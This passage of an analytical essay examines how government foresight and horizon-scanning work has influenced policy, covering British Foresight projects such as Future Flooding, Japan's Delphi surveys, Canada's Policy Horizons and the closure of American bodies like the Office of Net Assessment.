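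Ministers were much less successful at predicting where Britain would benefit. Small satellites did become a growth industry, but Airbus, which owned Britain's leading maker of them, built its factory for the OneWeb network in Florida. Willetts counts the first attempt at an orbital launch from British soil, in January 2023, as progress, although the rocket failed to reach orbit. Green Biologics, which he had cited as an example of synthetic biology, closed in 2019. Osborne praised a research programme that aimed to raise wheat yields to 20 tonnes per hectare in 20 years. British yields were about nine tonnes per hectare then and have usually been around eight since.

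The Life Study was meant to follow about 100,000 children from birth and link their medical and social records. It failed to recruit enough families and ended in 2016, having cost around £9 million. Cell and gene therapy went better, and Willetts credits a publicly funded centre with helping several start-ups reach valuations over a billion dollars.

Nobody has measured what the whole programme achieved. The National Audit Office found that the department had no common way of checking whether its science projects delivered the expected benefits. Willetts cites research by Stephen Roper of Warwick Business School, who found that firms with public research grants had grown 28% faster than similar firms after six years. This is good evidence for grants in general, though the firms that won them may have been better to begin with. It does not show that these eight technologies were a better choice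 than others.

### Japan's surveys and its five-year plans

Japan has produced a Science and Technology Basic Plan every five years since 1996. Its national Delphi surveys are supposed to inform these plans, but they have not always been finished early enough to do so. *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making*, Yoda's study of five foresight exercises between 1995 and 2007, reports that the second round of the sixth survey took place five months after the government had adopted the first plan. The seventh survey finished its second round only three months before the second plan. The eighth was the first to be ready in good time, with results in the 2004 financial year for a plan adopted in March 2006.

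Yoda asked participating scientists and engineers how much influence the exercises had on policy. Among participants in the eighth survey, 19% called it strong or moderately strong and 37% called it weak or moderately weak. The ratings for the two earlier surveys were lower, though the differences were within the margin of error. About 80% of respondents from each survey thought the influence was inadequate. Around half of that group blamed the government for making too little effort, and few blamed the method.

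In interviews, a panel member from the eighth survey said the survey had no effect on the third plan in their field. Another called it a "dictionary-like document" and said the ministries' own studies were more detailed and closer to the policy questions. Participants were more positive about a 2006–07 exercise that the government commissioned for a particular strategy, Innovation 25, and all the members Yoda interviewed said the strategy had used their work.

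The survey answers are opinions, some about events more than ten years earlier, and only 13 to 28% of the people contacted replied. Scientists may also expect too much, since a report can inform a decision without dictating it. But Yoda worked at the institute that ran the surveys, so the unflattering result went against his employer's interest. The few panel members who followed the effects most closely still gave an average rating of only 3.1 out of 5.

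Respondents in life science and in nanotechnology and materials, both priority fields in the government's plans, saw more influence from the surveys than other respondents did. The surveys may have helped these fields become priorities, or scientists whose fields were doing well may have been more willing to credit the surveys. Cuhls, whom Yoda cites, argued that being included among the Delphi topics helped research on earthquakes and solar cells continue.

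### When a forecast helps itself come true

If a survey does influence funding, its accuracy becomes harder to judge. Yoda describes a model of how this might work by Hajime Eto, who also studied Japanese forecasting. In the model, a Delphi survey produces agreement on which topics are important and when they will arrive. Funders give those topics priority, scientists move into them because they expect jobs there, and the extra people and money make success more likely. Some Japanese practitioners consider this the main purpose of the surveys and accuracy secondary.

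Suppose experts forecast 100 technologies and the government funds 40 of them. Twenty years later, 30 of the 40 have arrived, along with 30 of the other 60, so the realisation rate is 60%. Each technology may have had an even chance at the start, and the funding may have raised that chance to three in four. In that case the funding produced ten extra technologies, and the rate without it would have been 50%. Alternatively, officials may have picked the 40 most likely technologies, which would have done just as well without funding. The realisation rate is 60% in both cases, so it cannot show whether the funding made a difference.

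The same effect can hide mistakes. If a list leaves out a good technology, scientists may struggle to get money for it, and its slow progress will then seem to justify the omission. An evaluator who looked only at Britain in the late 1990s might have concluded that the foresight panels were right about nanotechnology.

This probably explains only a small part of the Japanese surveys' 70% realisation rate. Eto's model works only if the surveys strongly influence funding, and most of Yoda's respondents did not think they did. Funding also cannot guarantee a result, as the continuing lack of an HIV vaccine shows. British funding should have even less effect on whether a technology arrives anywhere in the world, because Britain did about 5% of the world's science in the 1990s. But it can easily determine whether a British company exists, so a count of successful start-ups in the eight fields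 is weak evidence that ministers chose well.

A fairer test would compare projects that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it, since the two groups should be of similar quality. Foresight Challenge, which rejected hundreds of applications, would have suited this test. The comparison would show what the funding achieved, but to learn whether foresight had chosen the right subjects, the government would also have had to fund some good projects on subjects outside the list.

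## Which British foresight reports changed policy

Most studies that Britain's Foresight programme published after 2002 were meant to change what government departments did, as well as what research they funded. *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme* (Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler, 2008) examined eight of these studies for signs that anyone in government had acted on them.

### A ranking of eight projects

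Three researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE) wrote the study. Their team held about 50 interviews with scientists, officials and outside users, ran web surveys, and read the reviews that the Foresight unit wrote a year after each project. They searched a press archive and coded Google results to see which organisations cited each project and whether they praised it. They also wrote a detailed case study of the flooding project.

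The Foresight unit commissioned the evaluation, which gave the reviewers a reason to be kind. But they wrote it as a confidential document, and it is franker than most commissioned work. It quotes one person who said many people regarded Foresight as "a joke", and another who complained that some of its papers were "rubbish".

The weak evidence behind the ranking is a bigger problem. Most survey respondents were academic scientists, who see little of what happens inside government departments. The public version omits the methods appendix and prints "XX" where the number of respondents should be. The Google results measure attention, which a report can get without prompting any action. Local authorities cited the flooding report about once each, and the reviewers concluded that the authorities had done little more than post it on their websites.

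| Project | Reviewers' rating | Main effect found in government |
|---|---|---|
| Future Flooding (2004) | Major in most sectors | Shaped a national strategy and helped to raise spending |
| Tackling Obesities (2007) | Major in most sectors | Informed a national strategy three months later |
| Infectious Diseases (2006) | Major but uneven | £1.5 million for a handheld device to diagnose plant and animal diseases |
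| Brain Science, Addiction and Drugs (2005) | Major but uneven | No specific effect on policy |
| Cognitive Systems (2002) | Moderate in some sectors | Helped to shape later research programmes |
| Intelligent Infrastructure (2006) | Moderate in some sectors | A joint research programme with £1.6 million from the transport department |
| Cyber Trust and Crime Prevention (2004) | Moderate in some sectors | Made cyber-security a priority for a network linking researchers and companies |
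| Electromagnetic Spectrum (2004) | Low or uncertain | Possible use by the defence ministry |

Brain Science ranked above the other technology projects because departments mentioned it fairly often, although the reviewers could not identify any major or specific effect on policy. They also struggled to find major effects in government for Cognitive Systems, Cyber Trust and Electromagnetic Spectrum.

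Intelligent Infrastructure, a study of how sensors and computing might change transport over 50 years, shows why claims of influence need checking. One researcher said the transport department had worked the project's scenarios into its business planning, but the reviewers could not find anyone there to confirm this. A senior local official remembered the study as "a bit of a five minute wonder", and only seven central government bodies mentioned it on their websites.

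The obesity project had a much clearer effect on policy. Its lead researchers sat on the panels that guided the government's January 2008 strategy, and the health department funded a new National Obesity Observatory at about £784,000 a year. Obesity had been on the government's agenda for around ten years, so a strategy was likely anyway. Public health experts told the reviewers they doubted one department could deliver changes on the scale the project described. Adult obesity in England still rose from about 24% in 2007 to about 29% in 2022.

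### Future Flooding, from question to budget

The project began in late 2002, after severe floods in 2000 had made ministers reconsider flood defence. The team examined how the risks of flooding and coastal erosion might change over the next 100 years, and how the government and private companies could best respond. They spent the first four months settling their questions and scenario outlines, then commissioned four or five large pieces of work. The project took about 18 months and cost around £1 million, roughly three times as much as a typical National Audit Office study.

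The researchers divided flooding into sources, such as heavy rain; pathways that carry the water, such as rivers; and receptors, the people and property it reaches. Panels of about 45 senior scientists judged how strongly each cause of flooding would change in four scenarios that combined different amounts of climate change and kinds of society. The team fed these judgements into a national computer model developed by the Environment Agency, which is responsible for flood defence in England.

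If policy stayed the same, the model showed annual losses rising in every scenario by the 2080s, with increases ranging from less than £1 billion to about £27 billion. Engineering, planning controls and other measures could together cut worst-case river and coastal losses from £20 billion to about £2 billion. To keep risk from rising, Britain would have to spend an average of £1–2 billion a year on rivers and coasts over the following 50 years, compared with about £480 million in 2003–04.

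Defra, the environment department, was the project's obvious owner, but some of its staff resented the project at first. One researcher thought the department was tolerating the work rather than supporting it, and the Environment Agency reportedly lobbied to do the study itself. The project team avoided telling either body what to do. The Office of Science and Technology, which then ran the programme, said in its summary that the findings were independent of government and were not government policy. One interviewee thought it was probably good that Defra's officials believed the ideas were their own.

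Defra published its flood strategy, *Making Space for Water*, in March 2005, 11 months after the project reported. The strategy adopted the idea of combining many kinds of measure. Specialists had discussed this for years, but officials said the project had brought it into the mainstream of government. One official estimated that the project had been "30 to 40 per cent significant" in the strategy. Another said that Defra would have done the work eventually, but less thoroughly. Both accounts are more believable than a claim that foresight created the policy, although neither official could know what would have happened without the project. Many of the same experts worked on both documents and would probably have advised Defra in any case.

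The effect on the budget was real, but smaller and less certain than some accounts suggest. Dunleavy and colleagues give the new spending as £800 million a year for three years in one place and £800 million in total over three years in another. Neither figure matches the Treasury's own 2007 text, in which spending would rise from £600 million in 2007–08 to £800 million in 2010–11, reaching that level only in the last year. Even £800 million a year was below the project's range, though that range was for average spending over 50 years.

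The Government Office for Science's *Mid-term Review* (2011), which two of the project's lead experts helped to write, says that the Treasury "directly attributed" the increase to the project. But in the passage it quotes, the Treasury wrote only that the project had highlighted the growing risk of floods and that spending would rise "in line with this". The quoted sentence also contains the word "both", so the Treasury must have named a second source that the quotation omits. Some of the worst floods in decades had struck England in summer 2007, a few months before the Treasury settled the budget, and they would have put pressure on any government to spend more.

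Officials told the LSE team that the project was an important part of the case for more money, though none thought it was the only reason. One said that anyone who asks the Treasury for more without supporting research "may as well forget it". This was the only one of the eight projects for which the reviewers found a specific effect on a Treasury decision.

The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Fifth Report* of 2007–08 complained that ministers kept repeating the £800 million figure, and judged that the settlement looked inadequate for the risks the country faced. The increase did not last. In 2010 the next government planned to give the Environment Agency £521 million for flood defence in 2011–12, down from an initial budget of £659 million for 2010–11. A respondent to a later survey said that these cuts departed from the project's advice on funding, but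 could not say whether they would have been deeper without the project.

That survey was published in *From flood science to flood policy* (Penning-Rowsell, Evans and colleagues, 2013), which looked back at the project seven years after it reported. Three of the four authors had worked on the project, so two Oxford researchers who had not been involved carried out the searches and wrote to 23 officials and experts, of whom 15 replied. Nearly all the replies were favourable, but the paper concludes that the project did not create the change in policy and instead "facilitated its legitimation". Defra had begun to move from building defences to managing risk well before 2004, and the project supported that change with figures and gave it authority.

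John Harman, the former chairman of the Environment Agency, gave the strongest evidence that the project mattered. He said that changes inside the agency would have taken much longer without it, and that ministers would probably have rejected some unpopular ones, such as letting the sea reclaim parts of the coast. If he is right, the project achieved a lot for the £1 million it cost.

Nobody can judge the accuracy of the forecasts until much later this century, but the 2007 floods provided an early, partial test. About two-thirds of the properties that flooded that year did so because heavy rain overwhelmed drains and ran over the ground. The project had identified this danger, and officials credited it with drawing attention to urban drainage. But it had studied rivers and coasts in much more depth, and two respondents called its treatment of flooding inside towns weak or cursory.

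### Why the technology projects had less effect

The two most influential projects began with a problem that a department already had to manage, while most of the weaker ones started from a technology and examined its possible effects. The eight cases suggest several reasons for the difference, but none fits every case.

Having a department with the responsibility and money to follow up a report clearly helps, but it is not always enough. Defra took up the flooding work and the health department took up the obesity work, while a researcher on the spectrum project said that its follow-up had "fallen between the boards". The transport department was an obvious owner for Intelligent Infrastructure and had a large budget, but it apparently did little beyond paying for some further research.

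Timing also helped the flooding and obesity reports, which each came out shortly before a government strategy on the same subject. Intelligent Infrastructure had similar opportunities. Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change and Rod Eddington's study of transport and the economy, both written for the government, appeared later in 2006. One researcher regretted that nobody had linked the project to Stern's review.

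Timing also makes influence harder to prove. If a foresight unit chooses subjects on which ministers are about to act, new policies will often follow its reports, whether or not the reports influenced them. Suppose a unit produces ten reports, and the government was already going to write strategies on eight of the subjects. An evaluator who counts the strategies that followed will credit the unit with eight successes, even if nobody in government read the reports.

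Quantified costs probably made a large difference. The flooding team gave the Treasury losses and spending in pounds, and several officials independently said that the strategy took its scale of investment from the project. An interviewee on the Brain Science project said that policymakers need the implications spelt out, "including the budgets". The flooding team could provide these figures partly because its project was better designed, but also because Britain had maps of its floodplains, records of past floods and a working model of the risk. Nobody had comparable data on the costs and benefits of a technology whose main uses did not yet exist.

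The flooding team also had a narrower question than most. Teams on some other projects commissioned reviews from many scientists without telling them clearly what to answer, and then could not combine the results. One lead researcher admitted that reviews from about 15 experts had played little or no part in the final report. The number of pages published does not explain the ranking. The infectious diseases project published 68 documents with over 3,000 pages and still had some effect. The spectrum project had the least effect and published 364 pages, the fewest of any project whose pages the reviewers could count in full.

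The flooding and obesity projects had most of these advantages at once, so eight cases cannot show which advantage mattered most. Penning-Rowsell and colleagues identify others in the flooding project that a foresight unit cannot easily reproduce. The government's chief scientific adviser, David King, treated the project as a top priority and helped it gain access across government. Almost every flood researcher in Britain took part, which left few people to dispute the findings. Engineers, researchers and officials in the field also welcomed the message because they all stood to gain from a larger budget. A report recommending that a department shrink, or that a powerful industry stop what it was doing, would have been a harder test of foresight.

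Cognitive Systems should be judged by a different standard because its purpose was to encourage research. It brought together brain scientists and computer scientists on subjects including artificial intelligence, and research funders followed it with new programmes. One of its researchers said that it would not have been close to policy even if the field had been mature.

The Government Office for Science has since applied many of these lessons when choosing subjects. According to its *Foresight projects* page, it asks whether a project has a clear customer in government, can inform an upcoming strategy, and could affect a significant policy outcome. These criteria should make its reports more useful to departments, but they would also count against a project like Cognitive Systems, whose subject had no customer in 2002 and became important later. A unit that wants to influence policy has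 good reason to study what departments already care about, which makes it less likely to warn them about something new.

### Advice sent to the prime minister

The Council for Science and Technology, a group of senior scientists and business people who advise the prime minister, writes letters that are much shorter than Foresight reports and usually recommend specific actions. *A review of the Council for Science and Technology* (Government Office for Science, 2021) studied three letters sent between 2016 and 2018. An intern interviewed 24 people who had written the letters or had to respond to them.

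The most successful of the three was about technology. In 2018 the council advised the government on how to regulate new inventions, and officials acted on all four recommendations. One team, the Better Regulation Executive, was responsible for carrying out the advice, and its staff had discussed the recommendations with the council's secretariat while they were being drafted. The government published a policy paper in 2019 and in 2020 set up the Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert group that advises on the rules new technologies will need. The recommendations were for changes to regulation that officials had the power to make, and could make without knowing which inventions would succeed.

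A 2017 letter on technology for people who need care made four recommendations, and officials carried out three of them. An interviewee said that the policy team had helped to draft those three, "if not written for themselves", while the fourth was unclear and partly outside the government's control. The interviewee also said that earlier Foresight work had helped to create the conditions for the letter by arguing for a single team to handle ageing policy. The third letter, on teaching entrepreneurship, reached the government while responsibility for universities was moving between departments, and had mixed results.

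Eight factors separated successful from unsuccessful advice in the interviews. Several match the LSE findings, including a clear aim, early contact with officials, knowledge of what ministers were planning, and an owner for the work. Interviewees also stressed specific recommendations, which Future Flooding had deliberately avoided. The two findings are compatible because Defra was already writing a strategy and could turn the flooding team's figures into its own proposals, whereas a team that has not been working on a subject needs specific recommendations.

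The evidence is no stronger than it is for the Foresight projects. The author could not establish that the letters had caused the government's actions, and people disagreed about how important the letters were even where a policy paper cited them. Policy officials, who would know most about this, were less likely than others to take part. The count of successes is also generous in places. For example, a recommendation to give inventors a single source of guidance on regulation counted as carried out, although officials had paused work on the online tool meant to provide it.

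Horizon scans may have even more trouble influencing decisions than these longer projects. *Integrating horizon scanning and strategic risk prioritisation using a weight of evidence* (Garnett, Lickorish and colleagues, 2016) draws on earlier reviews of scanning in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The problems it lists include a poor fit with how departments make decisions, officials' difficulty dealing with uncertainty, and a lack of meaningful evaluation.

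### Infectious diseases and the pandemic of 2020

The infectious diseases project is a good test of how much foreseeing a hazard helps a government. In 2006 the project published papers on the wildlife trade, on diseases that pass between animals and people in China, and on how global traffic spreads infection. It also studied handheld tests and machines that could screen large numbers of people, animals or goods. These subjects were highly relevant in early 2020.

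Dunleavy and colleagues found that the project had changed how some government scientists worked. It brought together experts on plant, animal and human diseases, which led the plant and animal specialists to develop a "biochip" that could compare a sample with about 30,000 known DNA patterns. A senior government scientist said they would not have thought of it without those meetings. This is good evidence of influence because the scientist was explaining the team's own decision. An official expected handheld devices of this kind to be in widespread use within five years. Rapid tests reached most British homes in 2021, but they were paper strips that detected a single virus.

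The reviewers wrote in 2008 that the project, which was devoted to detecting and identifying diseases, had "stood the test of time", although it was only two years old. The Covid-19 pandemic was a more serious test. On 12 March 2020 the government stopped testing people with mild symptoms outside hospital, largely because laboratories could not process enough samples, and Britain could not detect most cases.

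To prepare, the government would have had to pay for spare laboratories, trained staff and contracts with suppliers, even in years when nobody used them. The £1.5 million that the biochip received could not have bought these on the necessary scale. The project had also concentrated on technology. One interviewee called it "a technical fix" that lacked social science and economics, and some of the hardest questions in 2020 were when to close schools and how to support people who had to stay at home.

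Official inquiries have criticised how Britain planned for a pandemic, rather than a failure to imagine one. Two House of Commons committees concluded in 2021 that British planners had focused too much on influenza and learned too little from SARS and other recent epidemics. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in its first report, in July 2024, that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was designed for influenza and was more about coping with illness and deaths than stopping the infection from spreading.

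The government had also considered a new infectious disease, but had badly misjudged its possible scale. In its 2017 public risk register, it expected such a disease to cause up to 100 deaths, while Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. Officials who had read the 2006 papers would have known that a new virus might come from animals and travel quickly by air. They would still have had to decide how many deaths to plan for, which determined how much testing capacity seemed worth paying for.

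In 2016 ministers and officials also took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic and produced 22 lessons for the government. By June 2020 the government had fully acted on only eight of them, partly because it had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

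## Where foresight units sit in government and how long they last

Britain, Canada and Singapore each keep foresight in a different part of government. The British programme has spent most of its history in a science office, which came under the business department in the 2010s. Policy Horizons Canada reports through the employment department, and a committee of top officials from across government oversees it. In Singapore, the CSF is part of the Strategy Group, which coordinates plans across ministries from the Prime Minister's Office. If a unit's position in government determined its influence, the CSF should have changed the most decisions and the British programme the fewest.

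| Body | Who receives its work | Clearest evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Foresight programme | A lead department, whose minister chairs the project | It helped to shape a flood strategy and raise the flood budget |
| Britain's Cabinet Office programme, from 2013 | A group of permanent secretaries | Officials set up a cross-government group on scarce resources |
| Policy Horizons | A committee made up mostly of deputy ministers | The committee and user departments rate its work well |
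| Singapore's scenario office, later the CSF | Ministers and permanent secretaries | The failings of scenarios led to RAHS, another foresight tool |

The programme furthest from the head of government has the best-documented effect on a budget, though this may be partly because outsiders have studied it more closely. The three countries also differ too much in size and politics for a comparison to settle how much a unit's position matters. But within Britain, the eight Foresight projects that Dunleavy and colleagues ranked all came from one office, so its position cannot explain why their influence ranged from major to almost none.

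Britain also comes close to an experiment, because it moved the coordination of horizon scanning to the centre of government in 2013 and later moved it back.

### Why earlier British attempts failed

In 2012 Jeremy Heywood, the cabinet secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant, asked Jon Day to review horizon scanning across government. Day chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers. His report, the Cabinet Office's *Review of Cross-Government Horizon Scanning* (the Day Review), lists about 20 departments and agencies that scanned regularly. Day concluded that Britain did not lack the resources for the work. Several earlier reviews had tried to build scanning into the machinery of government "without enduring success".

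Day blamed the scanners for much of this. They often chose their own subjects, or accepted commissions without knowing what decision the work would inform, and so produced general studies that could not answer a specific question. Their reports were long and badly presented and rarely explained what the findings meant for policy. Practitioners used "horizon scanning" to mean one tool among several, while senior officials used it to mean any analysis of the long term.

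The ministers and senior officials who read the work were also at fault, because they had little time for problems that might arrive in 50 years or never. Nobody coordinated the work across government, so departments duplicated each other's studies, and findings that concerned several departments often did not reach the right people. Day also reported that people he consulted believed leaders who are not open to challenge ignore scanning altogether.

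He based this diagnosis on workshops, questionnaires and meetings with officials, and did not trace particular reports to see where they stalled. But it fits the separate evidence on the Foresight projects. Only part of it concerns where a unit sits in government, and moving a unit will not fix long reports that have no policy implications.

Day found that scanning a department did for itself often had more effect than work spanning several departments, because someone had usually commissioned it for a definite purpose. This counts against a central unit, since it suggests that being close to the people who will use a report helps more than being close to the prime minister. The flooding project was close to its users, although the environment department did not welcome it at first.

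A foresight unit in a science office could also contribute to Treasury guidance. The UK government told MPs that Foresight's Horizon Scanning Centre had identified eight groups of potentially disruptive technologies for the Treasury's guidance on the 2007 spending review. Every department was supposed to take them into account, but the government admitted in the same document that departments needed to make more use of horizon scanning in their planning.

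### The Cabinet Office programme

Day recommended that the cabinet secretary take personal responsibility for horizon scanning. Five or six permanent secretaries would meet under the cabinet secretary about three times a year to consider findings and decide what to do. A second group, mostly directors from several departments, would commission the work and select the most important results. One department would lead each study, drawing on a network of officials and outside experts. A secretariat of three or four people would provide support, and departments would have to find these posts from existing resources. Chambers (2013) reported in *New structure to help plan for long term* that the government accepted the recommendations in full.

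The House of Commons science committee examined the new programme within a year of its launch. The committee's chair, Andrew Miller, called the programme "little more than an echo chamber for Government views", according to UK Parliament's *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views* (2014). He objected that only civil servants belonged to the new bodies. Day had proposed adding an outside non-executive director to the top group for this reason. The MPs also objected that the programme had no website and gave only a marginal role to the Foresight unit, which they considered outstanding.

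The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee blamed Foresight's limited effect on policy largely on its location in the business department, and wanted the whole of GO-Science to move to the Cabinet Office. In its July 2014 reply, which the committee published as *Government horizon scanning* (2014), the government saw no compelling reason for the move and argued that GO-Science benefited from working beside the officials responsible for universities and innovation. The committee had already called this position illogical, because the government had just put horizon scanning in the Cabinet Office on the grounds that it affected every department.

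Ministers gave way on some points. Heywood had merged the Cabinet Office secretariat with GO-Science's Horizon Scanning Centre in March 2014, and the chief scientific adviser became joint chair of the directors' group. The government also denied shutting outsiders out. Over 200 people from government, industry and universities had attended a two-day symposium, and the network on emerging technologies included the Royal Society, the oil company BP and the engineering firm Arup as well as 29 government organisations. This partly answers the "echo chamber" charge, because outsiders had supplied evidence, but officials still decided which findings went to the top.

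In its reply, the government listed what it considered the highlights of the programme's first year. The programme had identified big data as a subject for further analysis, although Willetts had already made it one of the eight great technologies and secured money for it. Officials had begun work on a shared set of population figures. A study of how countries might restrict exports of their natural resources had led to a new group of directors, who would carry out several recommendations. That group might have had some effect, but the government named no policy or budget that the programme had changed.

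The programme received less senior attention than its position on the organisation chart would suggest. Heywood told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that he had met Oliver Letwin, the responsible minister, once about the programme, but that they had not yet had a substantive meeting. Letwin was then new to the role. The programme was also slow to publish. Day told MPs in December 2013 that it would normally publish its evidence. A year later, the team announced the publication of its first papers, including one on emerging technologies, in the Cabinet Office's *Horizon Scanning* (2014).

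The School of International Futures (SOIF) had doubted from the start that the programme would last. SOIF's *Will the UK Government’s new Horizon Scanning programme work?*, by a writer who had watched the previous British effort go through "managed decline" between 2009 and 2011, argued that the papers would reflect what departments already thought, because departments wrote them. It also argued that foresight would affect only "the poorly defended margins", because no rule obliged anyone to change a policy in response. Letwin had told MPs that if the programme did not work, the government would "pack up and go home".

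The programme was still running in January 2016, when Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning* (2016) described the cabinet secretary as ultimately responsible for it. Letwin left the government that July. It is unclear exactly when or why the programme ended, but the cross-government work is now back with the Government Office for Science.

The programme was a weak test of whether a central position helps, because it had only a handful of staff and a few years, and was designed to leave the writing to departments. It does show that being in the Cabinet Office and carrying the cabinet secretary's name were not enough to produce a visible change in policy or to keep the programme there.

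### Canada's disputed record

Judgements of the Canadian system differ sharply. The School of International Futures gave Canada its top rating for impact, but the 2024 Sustainable Governance Indicators (SGI), a set of expert assessments published by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, give the opposite view. SGI's *Sensemaking* says that the Canadian government "lacks official strategic foresight mechanisms" and that elections push it towards short-term decisions. It also says that Policy Horizons had a small budget and was "more or less canceled in the mid-2000s".

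The organisation became a foresight centre in 2010, published MetaScan 3 in 2014 and still exists, so the last claim is wrong if it means that the organisation disappeared. The assessors are more reliable on the centre of government. They found that neither the Prime Minister's Office nor the Privy Council Office, where the organisation began, has its own unit for medium- and long-term scenarios.

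Both assessments could be partly right. Deputy ministers on the steering committee can read and value the unit's work while the government as a whole has no procedure for acting on it. Singapore at least requires ministries to review their strategies against its scenarios. Canada's unit has important readers, but each also has a department to run, and none has to answer for a warning about a problem that no single department handles.

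SGI ranks Canada seventh for "sensemaking", a category that covers how well a government assesses new regulations and evaluates old policies, as well as its foresight. Canada's strength is in assessing regulations, and it is weaker at evaluating policies afterwards. According to the assessors, departments mostly evaluate their own programmes and rarely publish the results. This would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether any Canadian advisory unit had changed a decision.

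### The price of being close

People who read the work of a unit near the top of government can act on it, but they can also influence what the unit studies and how it words its conclusions, as in Singapore. In Day's design, findings passed through a lead department and a group of directors before reaching permanent secretaries, who decided whether to take them to the cabinet.

Even mild caution at each stage can remove most of the unwelcome findings. If officials at each of these three stages passed on 70% of the findings that suit current policy and 40% of those that challenge it, about 34% of the first group would reach ministers but only 6% of the second. This could happen without anyone suppressing a finding, and ministers would conclude that the scanners had found little to worry about.

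A distant unit faces less of this pressure. The flooding team could publish estimates of the money Britain needed without making them government policy. But a distant unit must persuade a department to take up its work, and most of the British technology projects failed to do so. The Day Review acknowledges this tension, saying a scan should be independent but also take account of current plans. Day proposed keeping the findings objective and separate from the policy implications, which officials would work out with the scanners. That is sensible, but officials could still object to a finding because of its implications.

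Policy Horizons Canada does not publish commentary on the government's policy decisions. This may well have helped it survive under both Conservative and Liberal governments. It also means the public cannot learn from the unit whether a current policy would fail in one of its scenarios.

### American closures

Leaders have come to regard the work of several well-known American foresight bodies as hostile. One was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress set up in the early 1970s to advise it on the consequences of new technologies. Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, to protect it from accusations of bias. Some Republicans distrusted it anyway, partly because its reports in the 1980s were sceptical of President Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. After Republicans won both houses in 1994, they described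 the office as wasteful and hostile to their interests. They closed it in 1995 by ending its funding, which did not require repealing the law that created it.

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment was much closer to its main reader, the secretary of defence. From 1973 its director advised the secretary on how American military strength compared with rivals' and where future threats might come from. Andrew Marshall held the post for 41 years. In a 1992 study for the office, Andrew Krepinevich, then on its staff, examined how precision weapons, sensors and computer networks could transform warfare. American strategists debated the subject for years afterwards.

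On 13 March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed, its staff reassigned and its contracts cancelled, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). Saving money is very unlikely to have been the main reason. A New York Times report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) put the office's cost at $10–20 million a year, and even the higher figure is only about one dollar in every 42,000 of the Pentagon's budget.

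Lubin (2025), in *Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan*, reported that the Republican senator Charles Grassley supported closing the office. Grassley had criticised its spending for years, and in 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the office could not fully document the work of a professor it had paid about $1 million. Krepinevich, writing for the think tank CNAS (2025), argued that the office had often supplied crucial insights by challenging conventional wisdom, and called for an urgent rethink. He was defending his former employer, but that does not affect his main point that a defence secretary has few other advisers whose job is to doubt the department's plans.

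*Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the Pentagon promised from the beginning to rebuild the office "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities". Hegseth restored it in October 2025 with less money and lower status. In August 2026, the Department of Defense's *Key Officials* (2026) still listed the director's old post among abolished positions, which suggests the new head does not have the same rank. Having to fit the department's priorities will also make it harder for the office to question them.

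Since 1997, American intelligence agencies had published an edition of Global Trends, a public series on the next 15 to 20 years, every four or five years. The series has not returned since August 2025, when Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the reports, and stopped the edition then in draft.

Gabbard's office, ODNI, accused the group in its *Fact Sheet* of pushing a partisan agenda, and said that the draft broke professional standards and "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". Breaking professional standards would be a good reason to reject a report, but conflict with the president's priorities would not, since a study of the next 20 years is most useful to a government when it finds a problem with current plans. Former officials told The New York Times that the report was rejected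 because its treatment of climate change was awkward for an administration that supports fossil fuels, an explanation repeated in Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Outsiders cannot judge which account is right without seeing the draft.

ODNI closed the Strategic Futures Group as part of a larger cut. It had nearly 2,000 employees in February 2025 and planned to keep about 1,300, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). ODNI estimated the savings from shrinking or merging several other bodies, but gave no estimate for the Strategic Futures Group. In September 2026 it was still presenting the elimination of "politicized offices" as an achievement.

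The intelligence agencies still publish a yearly threat report, and the 2026 edition of ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* has sections on AI and quantum computing. It does not replace Global Trends, because it deals mainly with the following year. A law of December 2020 requires the annual report, whereas Global Trends was published only by custom. The legal requirement makes the report harder to cancel, but it does not ensure that analysts write candidly. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that dismissals and the withdrawal of security clearances are teaching American intelligence staff that "silence is the only job security". If so, analysts may drop an unwelcome forecast before anyone has to stop its publication.

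A foresight unit can last for decades close to power. The Office of Net Assessment lasted 51 years beside the defence secretary, while the OTA lasted about 21 under a board designed for balance. All three bodies worked through several changes of government before one turned against them. They were all small and cheap, and few voters would notice if they vanished. Canada also abolished two larger advisory bodies, the Science Council and the Economic Council, in the early 1990s.

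### What a closure destroys

When a foresight unit closes, its published reports usually survive, but the staff disperse and take with them their knowledge of which experts proved reliable and why the team left things out. A successor then has to rebuild contacts and persuade new officials to read its work, as British horizon-scanning teams have had to do more than once.

A closure also makes it less likely that anyone will check the forecasts. *Global Trends 2025*, which the National Intelligence Council published in 2008, looked ahead to the year in which Gabbard abolished the group. Paul Pillar, a former intelligence officer, argues in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that the series foresaw pandemics and increased migration. The 2008 edition did warn that a new respiratory disease could spread around the world, and named the SARS coronavirus as a possible source. The 2017 edition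 included a scenario in which a pandemic in 2023 sharply reduced travel. These are real successes, but British and Singaporean officials also had pandemics on their lists, and a defender of the series will naturally choose its best forecasts. Academics could still score every claim in the published editions, but without the working papers, which might show how likely the analysts thought each development was.

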